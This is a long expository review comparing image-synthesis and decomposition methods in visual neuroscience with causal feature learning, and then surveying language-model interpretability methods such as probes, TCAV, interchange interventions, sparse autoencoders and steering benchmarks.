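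The search does not always find the best image. One site in IT responded more to photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown than to any evolved image. The difference was only 3.7% of the site's maximum rate, and the evolved images looked somewhat like the same person. Ponce and colleagues say it is unclear whether their images are the best possible, or whether a neuron should have a single best image.

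### How the generator affects the result

The generator determines which images the algorithm can find. Ponce and colleagues used DeePSim, which its developers trained on more than a million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that DeePSim learned to reconstruct photographs from the activity inside an image classifier. It can also produce a wide variety of contours, spots, colours and textures that do not resemble any object.

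Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested how much the generator matters. For each neural site, they ran two searches in parallel, one with DeePSim and one with BigGAN, a generator that makes realistic pictures of objects. They counted a search as successful if the response rose significantly above its starting level. The table shows their results for 154 pairs of searches in two monkeys:

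| Brain area | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate visual area | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Searches with BigGAN failed at every V1 site. In posterior IT, searches with BigGAN and DeePSim succeeded about equally often, but the resulting images could suggest very different descriptions of the same site. At one site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass, and the two images produced similar firing rates. An experimenter who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the site responded to birds.

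Wang and Ponce think that these neurons respond to local features that both images contain, such as the curve of the bird's neck. To test this, they mapped which parts of the images were associated with a site's activity. The maps from the two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and almost 0 when they came from different sites. The difference is statistically significant, but 0.13 is a weak correlation. Shared local features probably explain part of the response, and some sites may also respond to unrelated features.

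The choice of score also affects the result. Wang and Ponce found that neurons in posterior IT at first responded more to the DeePSim images and only later responded more to the object images, so counting spikes from a different period could produce different images. Ponce and colleagues also tried replacing the single-site score with the average activity of up to 32 sites. The searches succeeded in all three monkeys they tested, but the experimenters still chose the response variable beforehand.

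### Calculating an image from a model

Breeding images takes at least an hour for each neuron. It is also possible to record many neurons at once, train a model to predict their responses, and search for the best images inside the model. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this in V1 of five awake mice:

1. On the first day, show 5,000 photographs once each for half a second, and another 100 photographs ten times each. Record over 2,000 neurons.
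2. Overnight, train a neural network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph. A model like this is called an encoding model.
3. For a chosen neuron, start with a random image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase the predicted response.
4. On the following days, show the finished image to the same neuron and compare it with other stimuli.

In its simplest form, each adjustment in step 3 is

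new image = old image + η ∇f(old image),

where f is the neuron's predicted response and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇f contains one number for each pixel, which gives the rate at which the predicted response would rise if that pixel became brighter. The process stops when further adjustments no longer help. The researchers also added restrictions to this procedure ("regularization"), which limit the kinds of image it can produce.

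The standard picture of V1 predicts that the best image will be a Gabor patch, a set of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges. The calculated images instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. When Walker and Sinz showed them to the mice, most of the neurons responded more strongly to them than to the alternatives:

| Alternative stimulus | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the calculated image | Significantly stronger to the calculated image | Significantly stronger to the alternative |
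|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked to match the calculated image | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. The researchers chose the 750 neurons, 2% of the 37,379 in the pooled data, because their responses were reliable and the models predicted those responses reasonably well. The experiment therefore shows that some V1 neurons in mice respond best to complex shapes, but not how many.

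Step 4 is essential because a network trained on photographs can make wrong predictions about unfamiliar images. CFL's manipulator function often failed in its first round for the same reason. In this experiment, the predicted and real responses to the calculated images had an average correlation of 0.68, so the model was still useful outside its training data.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, also used a neural network to design images, but for sites in monkey V4. The images pushed activity at chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also tried to control whole populations of neurons independently, and describe their success as unprecedented but imperfect. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, continued this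 work in DiCarlo's group. They tested whether changing what the eyes see could modulate chosen neurons deep in the brain without affecting their neighbours. Such precise modulation usually requires invasive techniques.

Control of this kind is strong evidence that the images cause the activity, because the experimenter sets each image and measures the result. It does not identify which feature of the image is responsible. A researcher could reliably activate a neuron with a complicated pattern without knowing what that pattern shares with other images that have the same effect.

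Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images were more effective than images optimized with neural network models. That comparison favours evolving images when the goal is to find the strongest stimulus for one cell. With a model, however, researchers can study many neurons at once and run as many simulated experiments as they like, including tests of which changes to an image leave the response the same.

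### Models of human visual areas

Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks as encoding models of human brain areas. Researchers who build such models often start with a network already trained to classify objects, which amounts to a hypothesis about what the area does. Khosla and Wehbe instead trained theirs from scratch on about 35,000 images. The networks' predictions reached about 65% of the highest correlation with the measured responses that noise in the scans allowed, and a classification network trained on a million images did no better.

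The researchers then calculated the image that the model predicted would most excite each voxel. For the face-selective area, the images contained large and small overlapping circles that looked like faces. For the area associated with written words, they contained curves and lines like those in letters. Unlike Walker and Sinz, the researchers did not test these predictions on the brain.

Khosla and Wehbe avoided an image generator in their main analysis because a generator can introduce categories from its own training data. They cite Gu and colleagues, who used one to find images for the same face-selective area and got many pictures of dogs, possibly because ImageNet contains 120 dog breeds but no explicit categories for people. When Khosla and Wehbe added a generator to their own models, the images became easier to understand, so researchers have to weigh clearer images against the risk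 that the generator supplied part of the content.

Training networks without an area's preferred category may also partly solve the problem of missing stimuli. When the training data included no photographs of people, "heads" was still the best match for 1,935 voxels in the face-selective area, compared with 2,192 when people were included. The model trained without people also predicted the responses to new photographs of people well. Similarly, an encoding model might have predicted the response of Bae and colleagues' truck unit to trucks from the shapes that trucks share with other objects. This approach could not work for a feature that had nothing in common with the training images.

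### Decomposing responses to photographs

A third approach uses a fixed set of photographs and searches the responses for a small number of underlying patterns, called components. Khosla, Murty and Kanwisher (2022) used it to identify a component that responded selectively to food. The usual formula for a decomposition is

response of voxel v to image i ≈ Σₖ sᵢₖ wₖᵥ,

where sᵢₖ is the strength of component k for image i and wₖᵥ is that component's weight in voxel v. The algorithm has to estimate both sets of numbers from the responses alone.

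This can reveal a preference that no single voxel shows clearly. In an invented example, one voxel's response is 70% food component and 30% face component, and another's is 20% food and 80% face:

| Photograph | Food component | Face component | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pizza | 10 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| A portrait | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Someone eating | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The scanner records only the last two columns, and the algorithm is meant to recover the two before them. But the recorded responses would be the same if each voxel contained a single component of its own, with strengths of 7, 3 and 10 in the first voxel and 2, 8 and 10 in the second, so the researcher cannot tell from these data which explanation is right. Recording more voxels can rule out some of the alternatives, but the researcher generally also has to assume something about the components, such as that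 they are statistically independent or that each image activates only a few.

The researcher also has to decide how many components to use. A single component would have to combine food and faces, while too many might split food into several patterns. This is similar to choosing the number of groups in CFL. Someone then has to name each component by looking at the images for which it is strongest.

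### Food, or things people grasp?

*Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (2023) supports the food finding. Jain, Wang and colleagues used natural images and brain scans to identify two food-selective regions, and their results held across eight people. They point out that foods look very different from one another, which may have made this selectivity harder to find.

According to *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, some of the earliest evidence that part of the visual cortex responds selectively to food came from ordinary hypothesis-driven comparisons, like those researchers use to find areas for faces and scenes. The data-driven studies added to this by finding the same preference in responses to thousands of complex scenes, without looking for it specifically.

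That 2024 paper also disputes the label, because its results suggest that the visual cortex responds to food as a kind of graspable object. This fits Ritchie and colleagues' explanation for the overlap between food and tool areas. The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset include scissors and utensils, but none of the three data-driven food studies that used it reported selectivity for tools. One of them suggested that this was because it examined the underside of the visual cortex, while the clearest responses to tools are often on the side. If so, the choice of brain region helped determine which categories the analysis could find.

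In a 2026 study, Khosla and Wehbe also found selectivity for food, using a model of the whole ventral visual stream. But they used the Natural Scenes Dataset, as the earlier studies did, so their result is not independent and does not settle the matter. Any pattern peculiar to those photographs, such as how often food appears within reach, could affect all of these studies.

The method also makes graspability hard to discover. The labels cover objects, parts, colours, materials and textures, and a property that an apple shares with a hammer does not fit easily into any of these categories. Even for the face-selective area, the best match was "heads" because the labelled images had no separate category for faces.

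Researchers could test whether a response is to food or to graspable objects by showing people food that they don't pick up by hand and inedible objects that they do. This experiment would be hypothesis-driven, but its hypotheses would have come partly from a search that started without any.

### Comparison with CFL

The three approaches differ from CFL mainly in how they treat the response and in what they return:

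| Method | Does it vary the stimulus by experiment? | Does it learn the response variable? | What does it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding images | Yes, based on responses during the recording | No, the researcher chooses a score such as one neuron's spike count | One or more very effective images |
| Calculating images from a model | Yes, with photographs first and calculated images afterwards | No, the researcher chooses how to measure each neuron's response | A very effective image for each neuron, and a model that predicts responses to other images |
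| Decomposing responses | Yes, but only by showing a fixed set of photographs | Yes, as weighted patterns across voxels | A strength for each image on each component |
| CFL | It can use experimental data, or observational data followed by experiments | Yes, as groups of whole recordings | A partition of all the images and a partition of all the recordings |

All three neuroscience methods avoid ordinary confounding between the image and the response because the experimenter decides which image to show. Like CFL, however, they cannot separate features that always appear together in the images.

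The difference between a very effective image and a partition is especially important. For some neurons, the best image would be enough to determine the whole partition. Suppose a neuron's response depends only on a weighted sum of the pixels,

r = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where each x is a pixel's brightness relative to grey, each w is a weight and g is an increasing function. Among images with the same overall contrast, the best one has pixel values proportional to the weights. Anyone who knows this image can therefore tell which images have the same weighted sum and so produce the same response.

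Real neurons are often less simple. Complex cells in V1 respond equally well to the same bar in several positions, but an image search returns the bar in only one of them. Walker and Sinz found direct evidence of this problem in their mice. Most neurons responded more strongly to the calculated images than to the weights from their linear model, but the calculated images predicted responses less well when each was used as the weights in a linear formula.

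The best image from a search also gives some information about how neurons respond to other images. Ponce and colleagues took the final image from each of several searches and used an artificial neural network to find photographs that were similar to it, moderately different or very different. The neurons generally responded most to the similar photographs. This is useful for choosing further stimuli, but three levels of similarity fall far short of a partition of the images, and the result depends on the network that measures similarity.

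An encoding model comes much closer because it predicts a response to every image. A researcher could group images with similar predicted responses, as CFL's regression method does after training its own network. The first half of Walker and Sinz's experiment therefore provides the kind of data and model that CFL needs. CFL would group the images by their predicted effect on all the neurons together.

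Decomposition is closer to CFL because it learns a description of the response, but it may not ignore activity unrelated to the image. In Chalupka and colleagues' simulated experiment, it could easily return the rhythm of the bottom neurons as a component, unless the researcher first averaged the responses to repeated presentations of each image.

Unlike the experiments with monkeys, mice and people, Chalupka and colleagues' test of CFL in neuroscience used simulated neurons. The El Niño study and Huang and colleagues' analyses used real data, but not brain recordings. The simulation's success is therefore not evidence that CFL would work on a dataset like Walker and Sinz's.

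The number of groups is likely to be a difficulty. Suppose ten neurons each respond all or nothing to a different feature, and the features occur independently. The images then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different effects on the population, so the fundamental cause has 1,024 values. Even if every combination were equally common, 5,000 photographs would include only about five examples of each. Searching separately for each neuron would require finding only ten features in total, one per neuron.

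CFL could in principle describe the same system with ten subsidiary causes, one for each feature. But its procedure for finding them starts from the table of all the fundamental causes and effects, which would be the hardest part to estimate. The simulated experiment avoided this difficulty because its images had only two relevant features.

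## Finding interpretable concepts inside trained models

Researchers who study trained neural networks can name a concept and look for it in the network's activity, or let an algorithm learn features from that activity and name them afterwards. Neuroscientists face the same choice, but network researchers can also record every number in the network without noise, set any number to any value, and rerun the same input as often as they like.

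Most of this research concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers to compute a probability for each possible next token. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and many assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space.

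### Looking for a named concept

The simplest way to look for a concept is to train a probe. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the network on them, and fits a classifier to the activations h:

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training finds the weights w and the number b that best separate the two sets of texts. A simpler method, difference-in-means, sets w to the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

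An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned something that only appears alongside the concept in the researcher's examples, such as the hospital logos in Bae and colleagues' photographs of cats and dogs.

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method that takes the network's output into account, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras. She trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures. The concept activation vector v is the direction that leads most directly from "random" to "striped". For each photograph of a zebra, she then calculates

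S = ∇g(h) · v,

where g is the network's score for "zebra". S is the rate at which this score changes as the activations move slightly in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. She also repeats the test with different random pictures, to check that the result does not depend on one arbitrary set.

TCAV is more informative about causation than a probe, but it measures only whether very small changes raise the score, not by how much. If moving towards stripes raised the zebra score of every zebra photograph by a negligible amount, stripes would still get the highest possible TCAV score.

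### Testing a causal model of the network

An interchange intervention can test a whole hypothesis about how a network solves a problem. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses addition as an example. Suppose a researcher believes that a network adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, with an internal variable for "carry the one", and has a guess about which activations store this variable.

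Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations in a network trained to add numbers represent whether the ones digits produce a carry. She runs the network on 17 + 15, which requires a carry, and saves those activations. She then runs it on 12 + 14, which doesn't, and replaces the same activations with the saved ones. If she is right, the network will add a carried one to the tens and answer 36 instead of 26. She repeats this for many pairs of sums. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer.

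A model may spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations stores the carry in an addition problem and their difference stores something else. The activations are (6, 4) for 17 + 15 and (1, 3) for 12 + 14. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the first problem into the second gives (6, 3), which changes the difference as well as the sum. Changing only the carry requires (4, 6), which has the sum from the first problem and the difference from the second.

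Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Geiger and colleagues, looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations with a matrix R, replaces some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. Training adjusts R until the network's answers match the hypothesis as often as possible.

This training can also find directions that the network does not use. Suppose the output depends on the difference between two neurons that always have equal activations, such as (1, 1) for one input and (5, 5) for another. Replacing both activations from the first input with those from the second leaves the difference at 0, so the output stays the same. Replacing only the first neuron's activation gives (5, 1), which changes the output even though no ordinary input produces that state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each learned intervention with one that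 replaces the whole state. When only the learned intervention changes the output, researchers disagree about whether it reveals hidden causal structure or creates an illusion.

### Any network can match any algorithm

DAS permits only rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions that, for any network and any algorithm with the same outputs, some invertible function of the network's activations will match the two. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that the layer's activations can produce every possible output.

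A flexible enough function can recognize the input from its activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and store each one in a separate coordinate. After a researcher replaces one of these coordinates, the inverse function can return whatever activations produce the output the algorithm predicts. The outputs then match because of what the function can compute, so the match doesn't show how the network works.

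Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The untrained models could not do this, but with flexible functions their interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100%. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match. The function's complexity therefore provides information that accuracy does not, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy.

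Allowing only linear functions avoids the problem but can miss concepts that the network encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks sometimes use non-linear encodings, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable encoded this way in a large pretrained language model. Linearity is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, though researchers who look only for linear encodings are unlikely to find any others.

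A simple safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, which serves the same purpose as shuffling the El Niño data. If the search also succeeds on the untrained copy, its success on the trained network is weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

Even with a good control, DAS tests only the algorithms that someone has thought of. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model calculates 36 + 59, they found one feature for sums that end in 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, which together give 95. A researcher who tested only the schoolbook method would have had no reason to look for a feature that tracks approximate size.

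### How a sparse autoencoder works

Lindsey and colleagues learned these features first and named them afterwards. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers adopted because single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, which is possible if only a few concepts are relevant to any one token.

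An autoencoder usually compresses its input, but an SAE can expand it. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, slightly simplified, the two steps are

f(x) = σ(W x + b),

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₘ(x) dₘ.

The encoder calculates m numbers, and the function σ sets the negative ones to zero. Each number fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and each dᵢ is that feature's direction in the space of activations. The decoder adds up the directions to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize

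L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)).

The first term is the error of the approximation. The second penalizes the strengths of the features, which makes most of them zero for any given token. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

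Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens of text. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, but on average only 35 to 44 features were active for each token.

### The rabbit feature

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that Lindsey and colleagues found using a method closely related to the SAE. This example shows how researchers get from training to a causal claim.

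Without being given any concepts, the algorithm learns thousands of numbered features from activations on a large collection of text. To name a feature, researchers commonly show another language model some texts that activate it strongly and others that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They can test the answer by having a language model mark new texts for the proposed concept and comparing its marks with how strongly the feature activates on them. One of Lindsey and colleagues' features was labeled "rabbit".

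The researchers then asked the model for a rhyming couplet. It wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", followed by "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The rabbit feature was already active at the end of the first line, along with a feature for words that rhyme with "it". This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line.

To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rabbit feature at the end of the first line. After this intervention, the model wrote a different second line, ending in "habit". The feature's activity had therefore influenced the choice of rhyme rather than merely coinciding with it.

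There are two basic ways to intervene on a feature. Ablation removes it, and steering adds more of it:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ (ablation),

x′ = x + α dᵢ (steering),

where α sets the strength of the change. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies ablation to the original activation, as in the first formula, and not to the SAE's approximation of it. This matters because replacing x with x̂ would also change the output through approximation errors that have nothing to do with the feature.

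### Activations as micro-states

These steps correspond closely to those of CFL:

| CFL | Interpretability research |
|---|---|
| Micro-state, such as an image | The activations at one layer |
| Effect | The model's output, such as the probabilities of the next token |
| Observational evidence | The texts that activate a feature most strongly |
| Manipulation | Ablation, steering or replacing activations |
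| Macro-variable | A concept that summarizes many different activations |

In a network, everything that a layer passes on, for all the tokens, fully determines the output probabilities. No hidden confounder can affect the output by another route, so observing a complete state and setting it have the same result, and the observational partition is also the causal partition.

Confounding is again a problem when studying a single feature. The rabbit feature may often be active together with features for carrots, hunger and rhyme, which also affect the output, so its own effect can't be identified just from texts that activate it. Ablation can isolate that effect because it changes the rabbit feature and leaves the others in that layer unchanged.

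Applying CFL to a whole layer would produce a correct but unhelpful partition. Almost every text produces slightly different probabilities for the next token, so almost every state would get its own cell. If the effect were only whether "rabbit" is a highly probable next word, there would be two cells, one for the states that make it likely and one for the rest. Those two cells would not show that the model selected the word a line in advance, or that rhyme influenced the selection.

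An SAE describes a state as a combination of features, which is more economical than listing every combination separately, as CFL might have to.

### Features without effects

A sparse autoencoder learns the features that best approximate a model's activations, regardless of the model's output, so a feature it learns is not necessarily a cause of anything. Causal feature learning instead groups states by their effects.

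Consider an invented network that reads customer reviews and predicts whether the next sentence will be a complaint. Each review produces three activations:

| Activation | Value if present | Value if absent | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a hotel | 10 | 0 | None |
| Mention of a restaurant | 10 | 0 | None |
| Negative tone | 0.1 | 0 | Raises the probability of a complaint from 0.2 to 0.9 |

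The three are independent, and hotels and restaurants are each mentioned in one review in 20. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with λ = 1. When a review mentions a hotel, a hotel feature of strength f contributes (10 − f)² + f to the loss. This is smallest at f = 9.5, where it equals 9.75, compared with 100 if the SAE ignores the hotel. For a negative tone, the contribution is (0.1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 0. Leaving out the tone adds 0.01 to the error, while representing it fully would add 0.1 to the penalty.

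An SAE with two features would therefore learn "hotel" and "restaurant". Both would be easy to label, and ablating them would never change the output. A third feature would not help, because the SAE would use it for reviews that mention both a hotel and a restaurant. One feature of strength 13.6 in the combined direction has a smaller penalty than two features of strength 9.5. CFL would ignore hotels and restaurants and divide the states into two cells by tone.

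CFL would also merge states that an SAE keeps apart. If mentions of hotels and restaurants each raised the probability of the word "booking" by the same amount, the SAE would still have a separate feature for each. With that word as the outcome, CFL would put a review that mentions only a hotel in the same cell as one that mentions only a restaurant.

Researchers can detect the missing tone by running the rest of the network on the approximated activations, because the invented network would then make the same prediction for every review. Leask and colleagues ran this kind of test on their SAEs for GPT-2 Small. On a scale where 0% is the model's performance with the activations set to zero and 100% is its normal performance, their smallest SAE scored 91.5% and their largest 98%. These SAEs therefore keep most of the information that matters for the output. But the test evaluates the whole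 dictionary, so it doesn't show that any particular feature has an effect.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) removed individual features, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed each time. If a feature had one consistent effect, removing it would always change the scores in the same direction, varying only in size. Few features behaved this way. Features tied to static information, such as facts, more often had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features for operations that depend on the context mostly had diffuse effects.

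In CFL's terms, removing such a feature is an ambiguous manipulation, like changing total cholesterol. The effect of removing it may depend on the rest of the sentence, even if a label such as "rabbit" accurately describes when the feature is active.

Zeroing one feature can also change which features are active in a later layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that this happened in 74–89% of cases with five public pairs of TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A TopK SAE always keeps the same number of features active, and many inactive features fall just below the cutoff, so a small change is enough to replace one feature with another. Standard graphs of how features in one layer influence those in a later one assume that the same features stay active, so they miss most of this change. With a pair of SAEs that had no fixed number of active features,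 the features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change, which suggests that part of the problem comes from the TopK rule rather than the language model.

### Choosing features by their effects

Some newer methods take the output into account when they learn features. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and Baccus, 2026) trains an SAE on how much each hidden neuron contributes to the output, instead of on the activations themselves. In the invented network, hotels and restaurants would contribute nothing, so the SAE would have only the tone to represent. In tests on image classifiers, Melander and colleagues found that the method revealed causal processes that the activations alone did not, and allowed greater control over the output.

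*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) evaluates sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the model's output. One test replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and measures how much the output probabilities change. Another removes the strongest features and measures how much larger that change becomes.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) keeps ordinary SAEs but describes their features differently. It uses the model's weights to calculate which tokens a feature responds to and which tokens the feature makes more likely, then tests these predictions by intervention. A label like "rabbit" combines the two, even though a feature could respond to rabbits and promote words about carrots.

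All three methods bring interpretability closer to CFL, but none groups together states that have the same effects. A neuron's contribution depends on which output the researcher measures, just as CFL's fundamental cause does. If she changed the output from complaints to star ratings, different features might rank highest.

### Different features from the same activations

Given exact probabilities, CFL's definitions allow only one partition, but SAEs offer no such guarantee. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner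 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

Even by this fairly generous standard, the SAEs shared only 42% of their 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model. SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the features in each SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

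The unshared features were harder to label accurately on average, but some had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore probably miss concepts that another run would have found. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The older type of SAE, which uses a penalty instead of the TopK rule, was more stable.

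The size of the dictionary also affects the features. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features and found 657 features in the larger SAE with no close counterpart in the smaller one, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its approximation, so it had missed information.

Other features in larger SAEs split a broad concept into narrower ones or combined several simpler concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution even if the network represents colour and shape independently.

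To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one that had 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. To test the parts' labels, the researchers had a language model use them to pick the original feature from five options. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variance in the original ones.

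Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit their task. CFL suggests making this choice by keeping a combined feature, such as "blue square", only if its effect differs from what one would predict from "blue" and "square" separately. A difference means that colour and shape interact; without one, the combined feature adds nothing to a causal explanation.

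The instability also has a mathematical explanation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different features for the same input. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The activation (3, 1) equals 3d₁ + d₂ and also 2d₁ + √2d₃. Both sums are exact and use two features, so the training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 doesn't favor either one.

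Nelson and colleagues show that the choice becomes nearly unique if features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions and appear in enough different combinations, which rules out, for instance, two features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise argues that an algorithm that only approximates activations cannot, without further assumptions, reliably separate two features that are always active at once. An experimenter could separate them by changing one direction at a time, but would then be testing states that no text produces.

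Nelson and colleagues use their theory to modify the TopK design and report that the new version is more stable and approximates activations more accurately. A scientific variable must at least be stable, but stability is not evidence of causation, since every run could return the same "hotel" feature even if that feature had no effect on the output.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE features are the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

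Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a researcher's existing methods improves performance. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. In separate comparisons with ordinary probes, SAE probes were no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test examples differed systematically from the training examples.

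Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well methods detect a concept in text and how well they add it to a model's output, which is called steering. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 144 training examples per concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The steering score combines these three judgments and runs from 0 to 2.

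| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, with the feature chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, with the feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

SAEs did worse than difference-in-means on both tasks, and steering by any method in the table was far less effective than asking the model to include the concept. The two SAE rows show that much of the detection problem came from the feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

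However, the features that were better for detection were slightly worse for steering. The gap was even larger for probes, which were among the best methods for detecting a concept but worse than SAEs at producing it. A direction that only correlates with a concept can detect it well, but can't steer the model unless it also causes the model to express the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues' results understate how well SAEs can steer a model. By using supervision to select and label features, they brought SAE steering close to the reference score for LoRA, a common method of retraining part of a model. LoRA averaged 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' tests, well above the SAEs but below the 0.894 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs someone to supply the concept, so it makes SAEs more useful for hypothesis-driven work but not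 for finding new variables.

Peng and colleagues think these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering both start from a known concept, which clearly favors methods trained on examples of that concept. They argue that SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know which concept they are looking for, as with the rabbit feature. The concept itself may be familiar, like rabbits, but nobody could have specified it as the answer beforehand.

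A method can therefore do badly in the table and still be useful. A probe for "rabbit" would probably have worked well, but only someone who already suspected that the model planned its rhymes would have trained one. Peng and colleagues also note that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery, because researchers can check a proposed concept in the data without using the feature again.

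The division is less clear than they suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs for a form of discovery, looking for unexpected problems in datasets such as wrong labels and spurious correlations. The SAEs seemed promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results.

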